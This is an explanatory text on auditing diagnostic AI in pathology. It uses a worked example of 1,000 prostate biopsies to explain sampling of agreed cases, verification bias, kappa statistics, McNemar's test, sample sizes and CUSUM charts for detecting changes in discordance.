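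The audit found only one double miss, though, so its estimate of how often they happen is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from one missed cancer to about 51, which puts the pathologists' sensitivity between 87% and 98%.

Even if the reviewer finds no cancers in the 56 cases, the full group of 560 could still contain about 27 missed cancers, which would put sensitivity at about 92%. If the group contained 28, a random sample of 56 would include none of them about 5% of the time. If it contained only six, the reviewer would have to re-read about 220 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

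Few laboratories could re-read 220 benign biopsies every quarter, but a laboratory can combine its quarterly samples. If re-reading found no cancer in four quarterly samples of 56, the upper limit on the share of cancers among biopsies that both the pathologist and the AI called benign would drop from about 5% after one quarter to about 1.3% after four. The combined figure covers the whole year, so it could hide a problem that began in the last quarter.

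The double positives need checking too, because some benign tissue looks enough like cancer to mislead both the pathologist and the AI, and a review of discordant cases would miss these errors. If a random sample of 38 of the 380 double positives included one benign biopsy, about ten men in the whole group would have received a false diagnosis of cancer.

The discordant cases show that the pathologists found 18 cancers the AI missed, and the AI found eight the pathologists missed. These counts stay the same however many cancers both missed. A laboratory deciding whether the AI is worth having can therefore learn from the discordant cases alone that it found eight extra cancers and raised 32 false alarms. The laboratory needs the random sample to estimate how many cancers both missed.

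### Discrepant analysis and verification bias

Statisticians call checking only the disagreements "discrepant analysis", and they argued about it in the 1990s over tests for chlamydia. Researchers were comparing new DNA-based tests with culture, which misses some infections. When the DNA test was positive and the culture negative, they ran a further test, and if that was positive they counted the DNA result as correct. They didn't retest samples that were negative on both tests. In a 1996 article in *The Lancet*, the statistician Alula Hadgu objected that the method was biased in favour of the new test. Every disputed sample was initially counted as an error by the new test, so rechecking could only improve its score.

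The 1,000 biopsies show the same effect. Measured against the pathologists' diagnoses, the AI is right in 940 cases, or 94%. When the reviewers settle the 60 discordances, they decide ten in its favour (eight cancers that only the AI found and two false alarms by the pathologists), which raises its accuracy to 95%. If the double negatives include ten cancers that both the AI and the pathologists missed, its accuracy falls back to 94%. The review could not find those ten because it covered only discordant cases. The FDA's 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests advises manufacturers against using results revised in this way to estimate accuracy.

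Discrepant analysis produces an extreme form of verification bias, which also arises when pathologists order extra stains mainly for cases that they or the AI flag as suspicious. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for verification bias. For each test result, they calculated the share of checked patients who had the disease and applied it to everyone with that result.

Like the weighting of stained cases, the correction works only if the checked patients resemble the unchecked ones. Choosing which patients to check at random makes this true on average. A laboratory that has never re-read a double negative can't make the correction, because it has no results to scale up.

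Large, careful studies also skip further review when all the reports on a case agree. Snead, Azam and colleagues (2025), in *Variation within and between digital pathology and light microscopy*, tested whether pathologists reach the same diagnosis on a screen as under a microscope. Four pathologists read each of 2,024 cases both ways, at least six weeks apart, which gave eight reports per case. The team accepted the diagnosis as correct if all eight agreed.

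Relying on unanimity was reasonable for the study's purpose. Eight matching reports from four specialists are much better evidence than a match between one pathologist and one AI product. The study also mainly tested whether a pathologist's own diagnosis changed between screen and microscope, which doesn't require knowing the correct diagnosis. An audit meant to measure missed cancers can't rely on unanimity in the same way.

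### Sampling every group, and weighting the results

The remedy is stratified sampling, in which the laboratory divides the cases into groups, reviews a random sample from each, and weights each reviewed case by the number of cases it represents. The laboratory can review every discordant case and still learn about the other groups, as long as every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

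| Group | Cases | Reviewed | Cancers found | Weight | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 380 | 38 | 38 | 10 | 380 |
| AI alone positive | 40 | 40 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Pathologist alone positive | 20 | 20 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Both negative | 560 | 56 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 154 | 65 | | 416 |

The laboratory can use the 154 reviews to produce an estimate for all 1,000 cases, but it must weight the reviewed cases to match the full workload. The reviewers found 65 cancers, of which the pathologists had originally found 56, giving an unweighted sensitivity of 86%. This figure is too low because discordant cases make up 39% of the reviewed sample but only 6% of the workload.

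The same applies to American smear laboratories if they pick high-risk patients more often than others for the 10% they recheck. The extra checking makes sense for those patients, but the raw error rate in the sample will be higher than the laboratory's overall rate.

A laboratory that has kept the AI's raw scores can divide the double negatives further. Suppose 60 of the 560 scored just below the alert threshold. The reviewer might re-read 20 of those and 25 of the other 500, for a total of 45 cases instead of 56. Each cancer found in the near-threshold group would count as three in the estimate, and each one in the low-scoring group as 20. If missed cancers tend to score near the threshold, this method finds more of them with less work. If they don't, a single cancer found in the low-scoring group will change the estimate greatly.

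A laboratory that uses concurrent reading should randomly sample more cases from the double-positive and double-negative groups, because concurrent reading hides some errors among the agreements. Assessing individual pathologists also requires a much larger random sample, because 56 re-reads shared among eight pathologists come to seven each.

### Who settles a disagreement

Once the laboratory has chosen the cases, somebody has to decide what the right diagnosis was. The quickest way is to show a second pathologist both the original diagnosis and the AI output. They can go straight to the disputed area and often settle the disagreement in a minute. But they may defer to a senior colleague who signed the report, or to software that was right about the last few cases.

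A blinded reviewer, who sees neither opinion, avoids this problem but may miss the same tiny focus that the first pathologist missed. A reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to read the whole slide blind and record a diagnosis, then see the disputed area marked on the image without being told whether the pathologist or the AI marked it.

The reviewer shouldn't know that a case is disputed either. Reviewers who know that every slide is disputed may keep looking until they find something. The laboratory can prevent this by mixing the discordant cases with the random sample of agreed cases that the audit already includes.

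The review form needs a "neither" option because the reviewer may reach a third answer, as happened in ten of the 19 regraded cases in the English study.

A panel of three is more reliable than one reviewer, but it can still be wrong. If each member would get a difficult yes-or-no question right 70% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right 78% of the time. In practice their errors are related, because pathologists learn from the same textbooks and sometimes from each other, so a panel of close colleagues improves on a single reviewer by less than this. Members should record their votes before discussing the case, or they may simply defer to the most senior member.

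In Snead and colleagues' study, when the eight reports on a case differed in a way that mattered for treatment, the pathologists who had read it reviewed the images again together, with all the reports available, and agreed on a diagnosis. This works well for correcting slips, since someone who overlooked a finding will usually admit it when a colleague points it out. It is less suitable for an AI audit, because the pathologist under review would help decide whether they had made a mistake.

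Some disputes can be settled with evidence that doesn't depend on another person's opinion of the same slide.

| Evidence | What it can settle | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Extra stains | Often, whether a small focus is cancer | Does not settle the grade; the focus may be gone from the next slice of tissue |
| Molecular test | Whether a mutation predicted by the AI is there | Seldom shows who read the tissue structure correctly |
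| Later surgery | Whether the organ contains cancer, and its grade | Covers only patients who have the operation |
| Follow-up over years | Cancers that everyone missed | Slow; a later tumour may be new |

Surgery gives the pathologist the whole prostate to examine, but using it as the reference brings back verification bias, because surgeons operate mainly on men whose biopsies showed a cancer worth removing, and men with benign biopsies keep their prostates. The removed prostate may also contain a more aggressive tumour that the biopsy needle missed. In that case, the pathologist and the AI both graded the biopsy tissue correctly, even though the grade was too low for the patient.

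Follow-up can also be ambiguous. If a man with a benign biopsy develops prostate cancer three years later, the tumour may be new, the needle may have missed it, or it may have been present on the original slide. Someone has to re-examine that slide to find out.

### When the experts disagree with each other

Adding reviewers doesn't settle the disagreement in some cases, typically those that involve grading or the border between benign and malignant. If two of three specialists assign a prostate cancer to Grade Group 2 and the third assigns it to Grade Group 3, auditors can record Grade Group 2 as the reference diagnosis, but three other specialists might have favored Grade Group 3. It would be unfair to count the AI as wrong for assigning Grade Group 3, or as right for assigning Grade Group 2.

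The audit can instead record the range of the specialists' grades. If their grades run from Grade Group 2 to 3, a 2 or 3 from either the pathologist or the AI is within the range of expert disagreement, and the audit reports the case as unresolved. A Grade Group 1 or 5 would fall outside the range and deserve investigation. The laboratory should publish the number of unresolved cases next to the error rate, because otherwise it could lower its error rate by declaring more cases unresolved.

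The department can also act on disagreement among the experts. The College of American Pathologists suggests consensus conferences, agreed written criteria, and calibration sets, which are slides that everyone grades and then discusses. If two pathologists in the same department repeatedly disagree about whether cases are Grade Group 2 or 3, their patients may get different treatment, and changing the AI won't fix that.

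The College also suggests using grading scales with fewer steps, divided where treatment changes. It cites a study in which fewer categories improved agreement. Some of that improvement is automatic, because readers have fewer ways to differ. This is one reason auditors also use kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The suggestion still makes sense for patients, who gain little from a distinction that pathologists can't make reliably and doctors don't act on. The laboratory should keep the original grades so that it can regroup them if treatment guidelines change.

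### Which disagreements matter

A laboratory that treats every discordance equally will spend much of its time on trivial ones. *Department Wide Validation in Digital Pathology* compared diagnoses made from glass slides and from scans at a British hospital, and found discordances in 49 of 3,777 cases (1.3%). Thirty of the 49 had no clinical impact, sixteen involved a minor error in a secondary detail of the report, and three involved a significant error. In one of those three, the pathologist missed a tiny lymph-node metastasis on the screen, but the stage didn't change because the patient had cancer in other lymph nodes.

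Snead and colleagues wrote a guide in advance for each type of tissue, classing common differences between diagnoses as complete agreement, clinically unimportant or clinically important. If one pathologist diagnosed a stomach biopsy as "chronic gastritis" and another as "reactive gastritis", they counted that as complete agreement. For breast cancer, a difference between grade 1 and grade 2 was unimportant, a difference between grade 1 and grade 3 was important, and the importance of a difference between grade 2 and grade 3 depended on the case.

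The same difference can change category from case to case. Whether a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, was a high-risk or low-risk type mattered a great deal if the tumour came close to the cut edge, but not much if the surgeon had removed all of it with a wide margin.

Three pathologists who hadn't read the cases applied the guide. They worked from the written reports, without the slides, and didn't know who had made each diagnosis, at which hospital, or whether it was made from glass slides or on a screen. When they were unsure whether a difference would change treatment, they asked a clinician. This arrangement separates deciding which diagnosis was right from deciding how much the difference mattered. Laboratories often give both jobs to the same person, who is badly placed to judge how much a mistake mattered after just learning that a friend made it.

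A guide for prostate biopsies might look like this, though the laboratory would have to agree it with its own urologists.

| Difference from the reference diagnosis | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benign instead of Grade Group 3 | Important | A man who needs treatment may go without it |
| Grade Group 2 instead of 3 | Usually important | It may decide between monitoring and treatment |
| ASAP instead of Grade Group 1 | Depends on the case | The next step may be another biopsy or regular monitoring |
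| Grade Group 4 instead of 5 | Usually unimportant | The immediate treatment is seldom different |

The laboratory should apply this guide to the report that reached the patient. If the AI flags a benign gland and the pathologist rightly ignores it, the patient is unaffected, even if the error would have been serious without the pathologist. The laboratory should count the AI's errors separately, because they show what would happen if pathologists began to rely on it more.

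When a review finds an important error in an issued report, someone has to tell the clinical team. Snead and colleagues notified the hospital whenever their final diagnosis differed from the original in a way that could affect care. Their patient advisers agreed that the researchers didn't need to report differences that couldn't affect care.

### When no pathologist reads the case

All of this assumes that a pathologist diagnoses every case, so the audit has a diagnosis to compare with the AI output. The clearest discussion of what happens without a human reader comes from radiology, where *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers letting AI issue the report alone when it finds a chest X-ray normal. British law currently forbids this because a human has to sign the report, but one Oxipit product already has European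 approval for it.

Nash and colleagues point out that discrepancy audits stop working once radiologists no longer read the X-rays that the AI calls normal. Waiting for complaints isn't enough, because people seldom report problems with medical devices. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of these X-rays.

The 1,000 biopsies show how much would depend on that selection. The AI called 580 of them negative. The pathologist agreed on 560 and called the other 20 cancer. If all 580 were reported without a pathologist, the 18 cancers that the pathologists had caught would be missed, along with the ten or so that everyone had missed, about 28 in all. Without a second diagnosis, there would be no discordances to investigate. A random 10% re-read would cover 58 cases and find about three of the 28 cancers. That would be enough to show that something was wrong, but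 the other 25 patients would still have the wrong report.

A laboratory could try to reduce the misses by lowering the AI's threshold so that it clears only the most obviously normal cases. The chest X-ray studies that Nash and colleagues cite report sensitivities above 99% at such settings, but the AI then identifies only 28% to 67% of the normal X-rays as normal and leaves the rest for radiologists. The laboratory would still need random review to check whether the sensitivity held a year later.

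Random review would also help keep human readers in practice. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays will gradually lose their sense of what normal looks like, and they suggest mixing some normal X-rays back into the worklist. If the radiologists don't know which X-rays the AI has already cleared, those X-rays can also serve as the audit sample.

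## Measuring agreement and telling a real change from chance

The discordance rate will vary from one audit to the next even if nothing in the laboratory has changed. A rise from 6% to 8% may be due to the software, the pathologists, the patients or chance. A laboratory therefore needs a measure of agreement that it can compare fairly over time, and a rule, fixed in advance, for how large a change must be before anyone investigates.

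### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases that the pathologist and the AI put in the same category. In the example of 1,000 prostate biopsies, it is 94%.

Some of that agreement would occur by luck. The pathologists called 40% of the cases cancer, and the AI called 42% cancer. If each had handed out those labels at random, both would have chosen "cancer" in 16.8% of cases (0.40 × 0.42) and "benign" in 34.8% (0.60 × 0.58). They would have agreed on 51.6% without looking at a single slide. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement:

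kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the 1,000 biopsies, kappa is (0.94 − 0.516) ÷ (1 − 0.516), or 0.88. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

Now suppose the pathologist and the AI still disagree on 60 cases in 1,000, but cancer is rare.

| | Cancer common | Cancer rare |
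|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 380 | 20 |
| AI alone positive | 40 | 40 |
| Pathologist alone positive | 20 | 20 |
| Both negative | 560 | 920 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 51.6% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.37 |

When nearly every case is benign, two readers who nearly always choose "benign" will agree most of the time by chance. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and the same 60 disagreements make up most of the remaining 9.5 percentage points.

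*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with dogs. Two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs for an inherited abnormality and agreed on whether the dog should breed in 53 cases (88%). Kappa was only 0.18 because they passed almost every dog. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that about half the dogs passed, but kept the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

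Laboratories shouldn't base an audit standard on the labels in Landis and Koch's popular scale, where 0.88 counts as "almost perfect" agreement and 0.37 as "fair". *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of radiology research, notes that Landis and Koch themselves described their cut-offs as arbitrary.

### When a falling kappa is only a change in patients

The table slightly overstates the effect of case mix, because part of the fall in kappa reflects lower agreement on cancer cases. The AI flagged 380 of the 400 cases that the pathologists called cancer in the first column (95%) but only 20 of 40 in the second (50%), a drop that should worry an auditor.

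A change in case mix alone can lower kappa. Suppose the AI always flags 95% of the cases that pathologists call cancer and 6.7% of those they call benign, as in the first column. If pathologists call 40% of cases cancer, kappa is 0.88. If that share drops to 20%, perhaps because the hospital has started taking biopsies from lower-risk men, kappa drops to 0.82. At 4%, kappa is 0.51, though raw agreement has only fallen from 94.0% to 93.4%.

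A laboratory can check for this by separately reporting how often the AI flagged cases the pathologists diagnosed as cancer and how often it flagged cases they diagnosed as benign. If both rates hold steady while kappa falls, the case mix is the likely explanation. If either rate changes, the change is worth investigating, though the cause may still be a run of harder cases.

Statisticians have proposed several substitutes for kappa. One, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the raw agreement, minus 1. It is 0.88 in both columns of the table, but only because it is raw agreement on a different scale. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting such figures alongside kappa, not in place of it. For an audit, the full table of four counts is more useful than any of these statistics, since anyone can calculate them from it.

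### Weighted kappa for grades

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad. For a Grade Group, that makes little sense, because confusing 1 with 5 is far worse than confusing 1 with 2. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

Linear weights penalize a disagreement by the number of steps between the two grades. Quadratic weights square that number, so a three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement.

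The choice of weights can change kappa substantially. When Saraf and colleagues compared their AI's grades with the reference grades on the same slides, unweighted kappa was 0.53, linear kappa 0.76 and quadratic kappa 0.87. This suggests that most disagreements were between neighbouring grades, which is reassuring. But a laboratory that chose its weights after seeing the results could make the same agreement look mediocre or excellent. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol for another prostate AI, avoids this by specifying in advance that linear and quadratic kappa will both be reported, along with a full cross-table of the grades.

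That protocol uses a common coding, with benign as 0 and the Grade Groups as 1 to 5. This treats the step from benign to Grade Group 1 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, even though the second matters far less to the patient. A laboratory can set its own penalties using its guide to which differences matter clinically, but it then can't compare its kappa with anyone else's.

Kappa also depends on how hard the cases are. In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*, quadratic kappa between the AI and the pathologists' consensus was 0.90 and 0.86 in two groups of slides where at least six pathologists had given the same grade, and substantially lower when the harder slides were included. A laboratory that sets unresolved cases aside will therefore get a higher kappa, and if it sets aside more of them this year than last, kappa will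 rise for that reason alone.

### Which way the disagreements go

Suppose that next quarter the laboratory gets another 1,000 biopsies, again with 380 double positives and 560 double negatives, but the AI alone calls 20 cases cancer and the pathologist alone calls 40 cancer. Raw agreement is still 94% and kappa is still 0.88. An auditor who tracked only those two figures would miss that the number of cancers the pathologists diagnosed and the AI failed to flag has doubled.

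The laboratory should therefore count the two kinds of disagreement separately. McNemar's test checks whether they are lopsided. It ignores the agreements and compares the two discordant counts:

(40 − 20)² ÷ (40 + 20) = 6.67

If both readers were equally likely to be the one calling cancer when they disagreed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. With few discordant cases, the laboratory should use an exact version of the test, based on coin-toss probabilities. For example, the vets' seven disagreements in the dog study split six to one, which gives a p-value of 0.059 with the usual formula and 0.125 with the exact version.

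Vendors tend to design these tools to flag too much, so a lopsided split in disagreements isn't necessarily a fault. A change in the split matters more to an auditor. Each quarter has different patients, so the auditor can use an ordinary comparison of two separate groups. A shift at least as large as 40–20 to 20–40 would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. A shift from 40–20 to 30–30 or larger would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so even 60 disagreements per quarter are too few to detect a moderate shift reliably.

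For grades, the auditor can count how often the AI's grade is higher than the pathologist's and how often it is lower, and apply the same coin-toss test. *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer* compared an AI with 23 expert pathologists. On the 36 cases where fewer than two-thirds of the experts agreed, the AI matched their most common grade in 22, was lower in six and higher in eight, which is no sign that it tends to grade higher or lower than they do. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test would also account for the size of each difference.

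The direction of disagreement can be misleading if the two readers use different scales. The software in *AI-based prostate analysis system trained without human supervision to predict patient outcome* gives each tissue sample a score from 0 to 1 for how badly the patient is likely to do. Its score was worse than the pathologist's grade much more often than the reverse. But somebody had to decide which scores correspond to which grades, and a different choice would change how often each reader gave the worse rating. The paper also notes that neither scale is ground truth.

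### How many cases it takes to see a change

Suppose the discordance rate doubles from 6% to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this (80% power) with a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, the laboratory needs this many cases in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88] ÷ (0.12 − 0.06)²

That comes to roughly 350. Smaller changes need far more cases, because halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number.

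| Discordance rises from 6% to | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 18% | 110 |
| 12% | 350 |
| 9% | 1,200 |
| 8% | 2,550 |

A hospital with 1,000 prostate biopsies a year has 250 per quarter. If it compares each quarter with the one before, it has about a 65% chance of detecting a doubling of the disagreement rate from 6% to 12%. Comparing half-years raises the chance to about 91%, but the hospital has to wait longer for each result. With either comparison, it is unlikely to detect a rise from 6% to 8%.

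A laboratory that relies on concurrent reading and hides the AI output in one case in ten would collect only 100 independent diagnoses a year, so each period would have to last three and a half years.

A fixed baseline reduces the number of new cases an audit needs. If the laboratory already knows from several thousand past cases that its usual rate is 6%, it needs only about 150 new cases to have the same chance of detecting a doubling. A fixed baseline also makes gradual increases easier to detect. If the rate rises by half a percentage point per quarter, it will double in three years, but a laboratory that compares each quarter only with the last may not notice. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, make a similar criticism of charts that update their baseline as new results arrive.

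Auditors can easily overestimate how much data they have. Because errors cluster within a patient, 12 cores from one man are not 12 independent cases. Kowalska and colleagues raise this problem for two eyes of the same dog, where treating the eyes as independent makes results look more precise than they are. Suppose 100 men have 12 cores each, and discordances within a man are modestly correlated, at 0.2. The 1,200 cores then carry about as much information as 375 independent ones.

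The interval between audits also blurs changes. If the rate jumps from 6% to 12% halfway through a quarter, the quarter's average is 9%, and the laboratory may not see the full effect until the next audit. More frequent audits would show when the jump occurred, but each would contain fewer cases.

### Adding up the evidence case by case

A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) gets around this trade-off by updating after every case. E. S. Page devised it for factories in 1954, and hospitals later used it to monitor surgery. For a rise in discordance from 6% to 12%, it works like this:

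1. Start at zero.
2. Add 0.693 for each discordant case.
3. Subtract 0.066 for each concordant case.
4. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
5. If it reaches a preset limit, investigate.

Each score is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at a 12% discordance rate divided by its probability at 6%. A discordant case is twice as likely at 12%, so its score is ln(2) = 0.693. A concordant case is slightly less likely (88% against 94%), so its score is ln(0.88 ÷ 0.94) = −0.066.

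Eleven concordant cases cancel one discordant case. At a discordance rate of 6%, the running total falls by about 0.02 per case on average, so it stays near zero most of the time. At 12%, it rises by about 0.025 per case on average. With a limit of 3, five discordances in 12 consecutive cases would trigger a signal, as would eight in 46.

Dividing the chart's limit by its average rise gives a rough delay of 120 cases after the rate doubles. The true average delay is shorter, about 90 cases, because the chart can't fall below zero when a run of agreements happens to follow the change. A hospital with 1,000 biopsies a year would see 90 cases in about five weeks.

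Without the rule about zero, a good year would build up a large negative balance, and a later run of discordances would have to cancel all of it before anyone noticed.

A second chart can detect a fall in discordance, which might be good news but might also mean that pathologists have begun to defer to the AI. The laboratory can also keep separate charts for cases that only the AI called cancer and cases that only the pathologist called cancer, because a chart of all discordances would stay flat during the swap from 40–20 to 20–40.

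### Where to set the limit

A lower limit catches changes sooner but produces more false alarms. For the chart described above, the averages are approximately as follows.

| Limit | Cases between false alarms | Cases needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 90 |
| 4.5 | 5,000 | 150 |

With a limit of 3, the hospital would get about one false alarm a year, which might be acceptable if an investigation takes an afternoon. With a limit of 4.5, it would get about one every five years but would take roughly three weeks longer to detect a real doubling.

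Individual results vary widely around these averages, which clinicians find hard to use when choosing a limit. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, suggest that the hospital start with an easier choice, which is how large a chance of a false alarm it will accept over a year. They then find the limit by simulating many years in which nothing has changed and recording the chart's highest point in each. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance, it sets the limit at the value that the chart exceeds in only 5% of the simulated years. For 1,000 biopsies a year with 6% discordance, this gives a limit of almost 6 and an average delay of about 200 cases.

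Oddly, this method can flag a small hospital but not a large one with a worse rate. More cases mean more chances for a false alarm, so a large hospital needs a higher limit to keep the yearly risk at 5%. In German data on delays before hip-fracture surgery, Hubig and colleagues found that a large hospital stayed within its limit although a third of its patients had waited too long, while a smaller hospital with 29% triggered an alarm.

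No single limit suits every laboratory. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of models that predict patients' risk of disease, tried three limits on 48 simulated runs and recommended none of them. At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from five of the runs. The paper argues that each site has to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, using its own data from a stable period, and weigh the harm of a delay against the work of a needless investigation. It also warns that the average delay leaves out changes that are missed completely, so a strict limit can make detection look faster than it is.

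### Adjusting for the mix of cases

A discordance chart can signal because the cases have become harder. Charts of surgical deaths had the same problem, since some surgeons operate on sicker patients. Steiner and colleagues solved it by adjusting each score for the patient's preoperative risk.

A test of the method used data from 6,994 heart operations at a British centre. Trainee surgeons' patients had a death rate of 2.5%, against 6.6% overall, and the unadjusted chart signalled that the trainees were doing unusually well. But they had mostly operated on low-risk patients, and a consultant took over if an operation went badly. On the adjusted chart, the trainees did about as well as expected. An experienced surgeon's unadjusted chart signalled a rise in deaths, which also disappeared after adjustment. Without the adjustment, the hospital might have copied the trainees' technique and investigated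 one of its best surgeons.

The laboratory first estimates the probability, p, that each case will be discordant. If the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of discordance, the laboratory adds ln[2 ÷ (1 + p)] to the chart's running total for a discordant case and subtracts ln(1 + p) for a concordant one. Suppose that 2% of plainly benign biopsies (the easy cases) are discordant, and 20% of biopsies with a tiny suspicious focus (the hard cases). A discordance adds 0.67 for an easy case and 0.51 for a hard one, while an agreement subtracts only 0.02 for an easy case but 0.18 for a hard one. A pathologist who receives difficult referrals from other hospitals therefore doesn't look worse just for taking them.

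It is safer for the laboratory to adjust for factors that neither the pathologist nor the AI can affect, such as the patient's age, blood test results, number of cores and referring clinic. Steiner and colleagues warn that a surgeon who helps judge a patient's risk can inflate it, knowingly or not, and so always seem to do better than predicted. A pathologist who labels cases "difficult" after disagreeing with the AI would skew the adjustment in the same way. The AI's own confidence score is also a bad choice because it may change if the software deteriorates, and the adjustment would then hide the problem.

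Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found that the number of false alarms depended on the mix of patients even after risk adjustment. A laboratory that takes on a new kind of work should therefore rerun the simulation used to set its limit.

### Many charts, many false alarms

A department will probably want to break its results down by pathologist, site and diagnosis. Comparing each quarter's discordance rate with the baseline for eight pathologists, three sites and four diagnoses would take 15 tests. At the 5% level, if the tests were independent, the department would have a 54% chance of at least one false alarm each quarter, and would get about three a year.

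The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 15 would have to meet a threshold of 0.33% instead of 5%. This makes real changes harder to detect. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a doubling between two periods, the laboratory would need about 640 cases in each, up from 350. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found the same trade-off when it tested five methods for spotting changes in data over simulated 30-day periods. The correction cut false alarms substantially but often made the methods miss more real changes. The paper used census data, but the arithmetic is the same in medicine, and so is people's tendency to start ignoring alarms that are usually false.

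Some monitoring projects accept the extra false alarms that come from running many charts. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran a separate adjusted CUSUM chart for each finding that two chest X-ray products could report. They used 5,000 simulated runs to set each chart's limit so that the false-alarm risk was about 5%. They did not correct for the number of charts, and they acknowledge that some of their signals may be due to chance. In Hubig and colleagues' German data, 34 of 261 hospital charts signalled, but about 13 would have done so even if every hospital had been performing normally.

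A less wasteful approach is to choose one or two main charts for the whole department, act on those, and treat the breakdowns as clues about where to look. The laboratory could also control the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. This suits a large network that can investigate a few extra sites.

Another difficulty is that individual pathologists differ from one another by more than chance would explain. In *Stability of diagnostic rate in a cohort of 38,813 colorectal polyp specimens*, Bonert, Naqvi and colleagues (2021) charted how often pathologists in a Canadian region gave each of five diagnoses to bowel polyps. When they compared 27 pathologists with the group's median, two-thirds of the comparisons fell outside limits that chance alone should exceed only about 5% of the time. They also compared each year with the pathologist's own average for the 15 pathologists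 who read more than 150 specimens in each of the seven years, and 23% of those comparisons fell outside such limits.

So a pathologist's own past is a much better baseline than the group's average, but even that baseline varies too much for the textbook limits. A laboratory should measure how much each pathologist's discordance rate normally varies over several periods and widen the limits to match. Otherwise it will spend its time investigating ordinary differences in style. (The large differences between colleagues may deserve attention too, but they aren't evidence that anything has recently changed.)

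Breaking the data down also leaves very few cases in each group. Hubig and colleagues give the example of a complication that affects 1.25% of patients at a hospital with seven relevant patients a year. The chance of seeing no complications is 92% in a normal year and still 84% if the odds of a complication double. No choice of limit can fix that, so the sensible response is to combine several years or review each event individually.

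### Periodic audit or continuous monitoring?

Periodic audits can be very slow. Under the German system that Hubig and colleagues describe, hospitals submitted a year of data by the end of the following February, and up to a year and a half could pass between an event and any action. Woodall and Steiner, in *Debate*, warn that adding up surgical results over a period can delay detecting a problem, and they favour case-by-case charts. A CUSUM chart with a limit of 4.5 would detect a doubling in discordance after about eight weeks at the 1,000-biopsy hospital. A quarterly audit would typically take more than three months, plus the time to settle the disagreements.

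A discordance chart can run continuously because it needs no reference diagnosis, but without one it can't show whether the pathologist or the AI was wrong. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025), a radiology study, used CUSUM charts to track the AI's sensitivity directly, and in simulations the charts detected lasting changes quickly with few false alarms. To do this in practice, a hospital would have to confirm which patients had cancer, and it could update the chart only as those confirmations arrived.

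Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, consider it too expensive to keep supplying confirmed diagnoses, and acknowledge that periodic checks may find problems late. Each day, their software instead compares the last 30 days of chest X-rays with those from a reference period, using the images' appearance, the accompanying data and the AI's outputs. In a test on 90,581 studies from Massachusetts General Hospital, the measured difference rose sharply in mid-March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic reached the state.

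The alarm correctly detected that the X-rays had changed, but it was a poor indicator of changes in the AI's accuracy. For enlarged hearts, accuracy was within its usual range in 71% of the 30-day windows below the alarm threshold and in only 5% of those above it. For collapsed lungs, accuracy stayed within its usual range throughout, and for some findings it improved. Merkow and colleagues call the signal sensitive but not specific, and propose using it to decide when to carry out a proper performance audit.

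A pathology laboratory can combine the two approaches in the same way. It can update a discordance chart after every case and, as the College of American Pathologists suggests for AI, watch for unexplained changes in the share of positive results. Every quarter, it resolves the disagreements and re-reads a random sample of the agreements, which the chart can't check. If the chart signals a change between audits, the laboratory does the next audit early.

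The chart is most useful if pathologists record a diagnosis in every case before seeing the AI output. If they do so in only one case in ten, the 90 cases needed to detect a doubling with a limit of 3 will take nearly 11 months to collect, and the continuous chart will be slower than many periodic audits.

When the chart signals, it also helps show where to start investigating. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, treat the period since the chart last stood at zero as suspect. They pair it with a simpler chart of observed events minus expected events, which surgeons find easier to read. If the laboratory expected six discordances in that period and got 14, a pathologist with no statistical training can see that there were eight more than expected. But the simpler chart isn't a good alarm on its own. When Steiner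 and colleagues built a CUSUM from observed and expected deaths, it took an average of 485 patients to detect a doubling of the odds, compared with 215 for the version they proposed, at the same false-alarm rate.

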